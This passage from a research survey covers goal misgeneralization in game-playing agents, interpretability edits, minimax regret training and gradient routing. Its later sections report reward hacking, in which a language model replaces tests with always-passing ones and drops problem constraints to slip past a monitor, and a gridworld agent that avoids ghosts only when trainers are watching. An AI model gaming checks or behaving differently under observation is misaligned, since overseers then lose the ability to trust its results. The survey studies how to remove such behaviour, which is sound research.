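Goodfire also found that pruning the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%, as summarized in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). This suggests that few neurons matter much for any one input. But Li and Subramani found that the neurons that matter differ greatly from one example to the next, so a shortcut could still involve a great many of them. To remove a neuron, the experimenter has to know what it responds to and also what else depends on it, as the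 ablation of BERT's word-matching heads showed.

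## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per input, an agent in a game takes many actions in a row, so an observer can see where it is heading as well as whether it succeeds. Much of the research on agents with the wrong goal uses CoinRun, a simple game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent controls a character that starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin at the right. The agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character collects the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes.

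### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will collect some coins by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may just come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

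Langosco and colleagues sharply reduced goal misgeneralization by moving the coin to a random place in only 2% of the training levels, and reduced it further by moving more coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

The shortcut was harder to eliminate in a maze game where the agent plays as a mouse that has to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a larger region around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

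The wrong goal can also be an object. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. They trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key. Some even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in their inventory at the top of the screen.

### Keeping the skill but not the goal

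When a classifier mislabels a cow on a beach, it can be hard to tell whether it can no longer recognize cows or is applying a different rule. The difference is easier to see in an agent's behaviour. An agent that had lost its skill would die or get stuck, while the CoinRun agent plays well and ends up in the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use its skill to cause bad outcomes.

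They also define the difference formally, by asking whether a sequence of actions is more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal or if it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the probability of goal pursuit was 0.9999 for an agent that walked straight to where its target used to be, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorized a route and got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

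Repairing the CoinRun agent therefore means changing where it goes without damaging its skill at the game. This may be difficult because much of that skill consists of well-timed jumps to the right, and the same network components could support both the skill and the pursuit of the wrong goal.

The experimenter also has to identify correctly which wrong goal the agent learned. One of the agent's outputs, the actor, chooses actions. The other, the critic, predicts future reward, which guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's predictions were highest near the end wall, and that showing it a coin made no discernible difference. But when they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The actor had therefore learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall. Someone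 who looked only at the critic might try hiding the wall from the agent, which would probably not stop it from running right.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited the weights of a CoinRun agent to make it stop noticing particular hazards. They looked for directions (combinations of neurons) in the network's third layer that strongly affected the critic's prediction, and found some that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. To blind the agent to buzzsaws, they removed the buzzsaw direction from what later layers receive. Beigi and colleagues did the same with directions in their coding model, but Hilton and colleagues built the removal into the next layer's weights.

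The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that the agent failed because of each hazard.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

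The edits were precise, although collisions with enemies moving right rose, possibly because enemies can change direction. But the edits were incomplete, since making buzzsaws truly invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, and the edit raised it by only about 12, or 39% as much. Further editing produced about 50% of the effect of invisibility before it began to affect the agent's other abilities, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

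These edits probably hid an object from the agent without changing its goal. An agent could hit a buzzsaw because it failed to notice it or because it stopped avoiding it, but the edited layer mainly locates objects, so the first explanation is more likely. This kind of edit would not obviously help with "move right", which doesn't depend on any object that an experimenter could hide. Hilton and colleagues ask whether editing can improve an agent as well as degrade it.

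### Redirecting a mouse in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' mice, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was near the corner or near the point where the routes split.

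The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at them, the researchers found 11 that tracked the cheese. They then replaced these 11 channels' values with values from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

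Setting a single number in one of these channels to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. The mouse used the same skill and the same cheese-seeking circuit to reach a target the researchers had chosen. This edit worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other circuits for finding cheese.

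The researchers also tried to weaken cheese-seeking. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's internal state for a maze without cheese from its state for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's state while the mouse ran made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese. But a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The edit therefore seems mostly to have hidden cheese at one location, because removing the goal of finding cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was. This explanation is incomplete, since in a few mazes the mouse did not behave exactly as if the cheese were hidden.

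Cheese was the intended goal, so these edits could only make the mouse worse at its task. The experiment closest to removing the wrong goal used a top-right vector, the difference between the network's activations in a maze with an open path further into the corner and in the same maze without one. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. The vector may have represented the open path rather than the mouse's tendency to go to the corner.

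### Switching off "go up"

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, an Alignment Forum post about the same mouse, provides the most direct test of removal. It reports that channel 121 in the last convolutional layer was strongly active when the mouse should go up. When the cheese was in the region where it appeared during training, strong activity meant that the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes where the channel was strongly active, but it usually didn't find the cheese.

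The author then set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. In 15.7% of the mazes it found the cheese only after the change, and in 3.5% only before it, so chance can't explain the improvement.

However, the mouse starts in the bottom left corner, so in these mazes it rarely needs to go up. Any edit that made it less inclined to go up would help it reach the bottom right, even without making it better at seeking cheese. Similarly, removing heads from GPT-2 raised accuracy on some sentence pairs by making the model favour one answer. A better test would put the cheese in many places, including above the mouse, and ablate random channels for comparison, but the post reports neither.

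A similar channel for "go right" seems to pass on that direction whether it leads to the cheese or the corner. When the cheese was outside the training region and this channel was strongly active at a fork, the cheese was to the right in 33% of cases and the corner in the other 67%. Deleting the channel would therefore interfere with both goals, which may explain why removal is difficult at this point in the network. To remove only the wrong goal, an experimenter would have to find out why the channel becomes active on the way to the corner.

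This is very thin evidence that removing a wrong goal can help an agent, because it comes from one channel in one network, tested with the cheese in one position. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) also examined a network trained on mazes and found a bias towards the top right corner. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a related study of a game with keys and doors, says the most critical next step is to repeat such findings in other environments and network designs. No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have removed a wrong goal from an ordinarily trained game-playing agent and shown that the agent then pursued the intended one. Gradient routing has been used in a gridworld, but it prepares the network for the removal during training.

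### Telling an outweighed goal from a missing one

As with the cow classifier, removing the wrong goal can help only if the agent has also learned the intended one. Suppose a CoinRun agent has just run past a coin and can move left or right. Its "move right" circuit adds 3 to the logit for right, and a coin circuit adds 2 to the logit for left. Ablating the "move right" circuit would probably make this agent turn back for the coin. After the same ablation, an agent with no coin circuit would wander back and forth until it died or time ran out.

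An experimenter can test for a coin circuit before removing anything. In the agent with both circuits, moving the coin from behind the character to in front of it raises the probability of moving right from 73% to 99%. In the agent without a coin circuit, the probability stays at 95%. Moving another visible object, such as a box, would show whether the effect is specific to the coin.

The evidence would be stronger if, after an ablation, the agent collected coins on either side of it in new levels while still avoiding hazards, and if ablating the coin circuit as well undid the improvement. Finding a coin detector would not be enough to show that the agent pursues coins. Hilton and colleagues' agent had one, and when it mistook a background shape for a coin, the critic's predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. The detector affected that prediction, but this doesn't show that the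 agent would turn back for a coin.

By these standards, the maze mouse had learned something about seeking cheese, since moving the cheese, or just the network's representation of it, changed where the mouse went. Training encouraged this because reaching the 5 × 5 region didn't guarantee finding the cheese inside it. The standard CoinRun agent could earn every available reward by running right, and there is little sign that its actor learned to seek the coin, so removing "move right" would probably leave it without a useful goal.

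Earlier training can also affect which goals an agent has. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained many of the agents on a second object, and tested agents by letting them choose between pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that no longer earned a reward. If the two training objects shared a feature, such as shape, agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

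Retraining an agent on the intended goal may therefore leave the old goal in place. If the old shortcut still works during retraining, the agent may learn little about the intended goal, so it would have less to guide it toward that goal after an ablation. Brown and Young studied only behaviour, so their results don't show whether an experimenter could separate the two goals inside the network.

### Training on the levels where the goals differ

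The alternative is to make sure the agent learns the intended goal in the first place. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) do this by concentrating training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what is possible. They call this shortfall regret. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average return (total reward, with later rewards counting for less) of an agent with policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, its regret is

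$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax regret training is designed to minimize a policy's largest regret on any level, instead of maximizing its average return as ordinary training does.

Suppose there are only two levels. The cheese is in the corner in level A, which makes up 99.9% of training, and elsewhere in level B, the other 0.1%. The best possible return on each level is 1. One policy always goes to the corner, and another goes to the cheese but makes a few mistakes.

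| Policy | Return on A | Return on B | Average return in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training tends to produce the corner policy because level B is too rare to matter, whereas minimax regret training tends to produce the cheese policy. In practice, a second program, the adversary, picks training levels to maximize the agent's regret. If the agent goes to the corner, the adversary picks level B until the agent learns to find the cheese.

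Training against a regret-based adversary resembles group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group, but the experimenter doesn't have to label the groups or know what the shortcut is. If a wall completely blocks the cheese, every policy gets zero return, so an adversary that looked only for low returns could keep choosing that level. A regret-based adversary would gain nothing by choosing it, because regret is the best possible return minus the agent's return, and both are zero.

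Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy can come close to the best average return and still pursue the wrong goal if the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are rare enough. They also proved that a policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. This guarantee assumes that the agent can see the whole level and that the adversary finds the worst one.

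Real adversaries are less thorough, so the researchers tested several in three small maze games. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the two goals, testing values from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. When the wrong goal was a corner, ordinary training needed about 10% before the agent reliably went to the cheese. All regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. When the wrong goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, ordinary training already succeeded at 1%.

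The best method was ACCEL, which stores high-regret levels and makes edited copies of them. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three games even at 0.001%. Otherwise, it used the highest return the agent had ever achieved as an estimate of the best return. Suppose the best possible return is 0.9, the agent now gets 0.2, and its highest return so far is 0.3. The true regret is 0.7, but the estimate is only 0.1, so the adversary may skip a level the agent needs. In the game with keys and chests, where the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance on the levels that mattered, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

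The method must also be able to find levels that separate the goals. When 0% of the training levels do so, an adversary that only replays those levels can never find one. ACCEL could still prevent goal misgeneralization when its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The game must then reward the agent correctly on them, which is easy for cheese in a maze but may be much harder when the intended goal is difficult to specify.

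## Training a network so that the unwanted part can be cut out

Most of the experiments so far started with a trained network and searched it for the part responsible for the shortcut. Ordinary training does nothing to keep that part separate, and in some of the addition networks the same neurons held both the rule and the wrong answers. An experimenter who controls the training can instead choose a part of the network in advance, make the unwanted computation develop there, and delete that part after training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced a general way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024).

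### Controlling which weights learn from which examples

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing lets the experimenter decide which weights each example may change. In its simplest form, the update to a block of weights $\theta_k$ after example $x$ is

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\, m_k(x)\, \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \theta_k},$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $m_k(x)$ is a mask value, usually 0 or 1, that depends on the kind of example. The mask affects only learning, so the network still uses every block to produce its answer. (Cloud and colleagues put the mask on the neurons' outputs, which also stops the gradient from passing through those neurons to earlier layers.)

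One example is a network with two blocks, one to keep and one to delete, whose outputs add up to a score for "cow". Each block has a weight for cow shapes and a weight for grass, and all four weights start at 0. Some training photographs are close-ups of a cow with no grass, and others show herds so distant that only the grass is visible. The correct score for both is 4, and the loss is the squared error.

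With ordinary training, the pictures of distant herds raise both grass weights equally, until each is 2, so deleting one block leaves a grass weight of 2 in the other. With routing, those pictures update only the removable block, which ends up with a grass weight of 4, and the close-ups update only the kept block, which ends up with a shape weight of 4. After the deletion, grass adds nothing to the score, and a close-up of a cow still scores 4.

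### Digits, stories and a gridworld

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing on an autoencoder that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16. To check the split, they trained a separate network to reconstruct every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. Over 20 runs, its average error per pixel was 0.31–0.33 on the digits 0–4 and 0.08–0.09 on 5–9. The split required a strong penalty on the size of the 32 numbers. Without this penalty, an autoencoder trained on only half of the digits still keeps the information needed to reconstruct the others.

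They then trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising its loss by 1.69 on texts about virology and biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A little further training on web text repaired most of the general damage. Even after retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss on such texts was 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text.

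The experiment closest to removing a wrong goal used an agent on a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to go to the diamond, but in some episodes its trainers couldn't see which of the two it had reached. The agent could tell which squares they were watching. Its network had a "diamond" module, a "ghost" module and a gate that chose how to mix them. When the trainers saw which object the agent had reached, they updated only the module for that object and trained the gate to select it. In other episodes, they updated the whole network.

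Using only the diamond module at the end, the agent did better than chance when the trainers had watched 1% of the time. At 5%, it did about as well as the alternatives with six times as much oversight. Another agent was trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty for reaching a ghost while the trainers were watching. It learned to avoid watched ghosts and go to nearby unwatched ones.

So deleting a wrong goal can leave an agent that pursues the intended one, at least when training has kept the two in separate modules. But the network was tiny, and either module could steer the agent by itself. Cloud and colleagues point out that an agent may not behave coherently after losing a module it normally uses.

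### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues argue for routing over the simpler option of leaving labelled unwanted examples out of training, because labels are rarely complete and routing also affects unlabelled examples. They call this effect absorption. Labelled examples build a feature in the removable block, and the network then uses that feature on similar unlabelled examples. This already reduces the error, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the feature.

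In the cow example, suppose that labelled photographs have raised the removable block's grass weight to 3 before the network trains on unlabelled photographs of distant herds. The score for the unlabelled photographs is then short by only 1, and the two blocks split the correction equally, so the kept block ends up with a grass weight of 0.5. If the experimenter had thrown out the labelled photographs instead, the network would have learned a grass weight of 4 from the unlabelled ones.

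In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. Unlabelled Spanish changed the Spanish part of the network much more than unlabelled English did.

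This is good evidence for absorption, but English and Spanish are easy to tell apart, and even the largest of these models was small. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same difference in update sizes in small models that had learned to cheat, but did not find a strong one. They describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

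### Memorization sinks and larger models

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to isolate memorized stories and found two drawbacks to routing each kind of data strictly to its own neurons. The kept neurons learned nothing from the stories routed elsewhere, so the model became worse overall. The kept neurons also came to depend on the removable ones, because both were active during training. In the cow example, if the removable block already adds 1 to the score of a close-up, the kept block's shape weight will stop at 3, and the score will be too low once the removable block is deleted.

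The alternative is to have every text use all of the shared neurons plus its own fixed selection from a pool of "sink" neurons. Training on other texts keeps overwriting what the shared neurons have memorized about one story. That story's sinks are active less often, so less is overwritten there, and they gradually take over the memorized details. The shared neurons still learn what many texts have in common, and they can't rely on any particular sink because the selection differs from text to text. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones.

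Later work applied these ideas to whole topics and sources. Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate small module for each of four specialized subjects. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own selection of sinks. Switching off an article's sinks removed facts found only in that article but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere.

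| Method | Largest model | What it can remove | General ability afterwards | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to reserved heads and neurons (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million parameters | Biology | Like ordinary training with 5–6% less computation | 350 training steps to recover, the same as after strict data filtering |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp code | Close to ordinary training | Similar to data filtering |
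| Memorization sinks | 1.7 billion | Repeated stories | Similar to ordinary training | Not tested |
| Sinks for each source | 1 billion | Single articles, the Harry Potter books | 0.560 on four benchmarks, against 0.555 for an ordinary model | Similar to a model that never saw the books |

Removing knowledge from a finished model was much easier to reverse. In Shilov and colleagues' test, a model treated with a standard removal method relearned its biology knowledge in 50 steps, and after another such method the Harry Potter text returned within 10 steps. Resistance to relearning would be useful for deleted shortcuts too, but it has limits. Roland and colleagues retrained on only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that with far more data, even a model that had never seen the knowledge would learn part of it.

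Roland and colleagues also tested incomplete labels, using an 800-million-parameter model. They measured the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss on the removed subjects, so a lower share means better removal. With half of the data unlabelled, the share was 60% for removable modules and 85% for data filtering. With complete labels, removable modules, data filtering and small adapters trained after the main model all worked about equally well. The modules' main advantage was then that one training run could produce many versions of the model.

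### Which examples belong to the shortcut?

None of these experiments used a dataset like Waterbirds. Such data would be harder to route than Spanish or biology, because most photographs fit both the intended rule and the shortcut. For example, a grass detector and a shape detector would both correctly label a photograph of a cow in a field, so the label doesn't determine which one to train.

If an experimenter sent every photograph with grass to the removable block, the kept block would learn only from cows on sand and other exceptions, which is much the same as training on disambiguating examples alone. Labelling only some of the grass photographs relies on absorption, which could also suppress the intended rule. Once the removable block's grass weight is 4, an ordinary photograph of a cow on grass already gets the right score, so the kept block has no error to learn the cow's shape from.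 Deleting the grass detector would then leave a network that can't recognize cows.

Memorization sinks don't solve this problem either. Like Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit, they separate details that help with one text from patterns that help with many, so the shared neurons would learn the grass detector.

Routing can also fail when the intended rule uses the shortcut's output. BERT's word-matching heads served both the overlap shortcut and the check on word order, so if word matching were confined to a removable block, removing the block would leave the check without its input. The usual precaution is to switch the block off for part of training, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. The rest of BERT would then have to develop its own word matching, and it could relearn the overlap shortcut too, unless the examples in that part of training penalized the shortcut.

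### Routing cheats instead of penalizing them

Marking examples is easier when the shortcut is visible in what the model does. Ward and colleagues used routing against reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The model had to combine given numbers into a target number and return both a solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the rule that each number be used once, or by substituting an easier problem. An automatic monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

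The researchers added two sets of neurons to each MLP, one of which could be removed later. When the monitor flagged an attempt, training updated only the removable set. Otherwise, it updated both sets. The researchers also switched off the removable set and trained the model on programming problems where it could not cheat.

Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards, it cheated in some way in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before this training began, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems in a version of the task that ruled out cheating. When flagged attempts were penalized instead, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the number rule in about 26% of its attempts. Without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of its attempts after one of the two sets of neurons was deleted. These averages come from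 eight seeds for routing and three for each alternative.

Absorption need not be the explanation. The model was already earning the full reward by replacing the test, so it had little reason to discover the cheats that the monitor missed. But routing also worked in some smaller tests where the model did use undetected cheats throughout training. In one, a 135-million-parameter model earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor missed only "indeed". A penalty taught the model to keep writing "indeed", whereas routing and deletion largely removed both kinds of word. (In these small tests, Ward and colleagues combined routing with some penalized training.)

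Routing failed in a version of a sorting task because the model tried to cheat on every prompt, leaving no honest attempts for training to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there. Switching off the removable set during part of the training also mattered in the six small tasks. Without that step, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of them and below the untrained model's in a third.

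### Fewer labels, or different ones

Routing can need fewer labels than filtering. Ward and colleagues used routing to train Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheats. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never cheated, while a model trained with every cheat filtered out cheated about 30% of the time. The two models solved about the same number of tasks honestly. Without that instruction, both models and a control trained without routing each cheated on less than about 5% of tasks, so it is unclear whether the labels help in normal use. Each result comes from a single training run.

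A label for routing also differs from a disambiguating example, because it has to identify an attempt as a cheat but nobody has to supply the honest solution. This is useful when people can recognize some cheats more easily than they can write a reward function that never rewards cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to reduce the labelling further by using a direction in the model's internal state to pick out the cheats, but reports that this doesn't work in realistic settings.

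When some examples can distinguish the intended goal from the shortcut, training on them is probably the better choice. In the gridworld, an agent trained on a small share of the episodes also learned to reach the diamond eventually, because its trainers knew the outcome even on unwatched squares, while an agent trained only on the watched episodes never did. A few labels were enough as long as some came from situations where the two goals led to different behaviour. Similarly, when Ward and colleagues changed the number task so that cheating earned nothing on half of the prompts, every method solved about the same number of problems honestly. In this version, a method without routing also matched routing on the cheating rate by asking the model to cheat during training and dropping the request afterwards.
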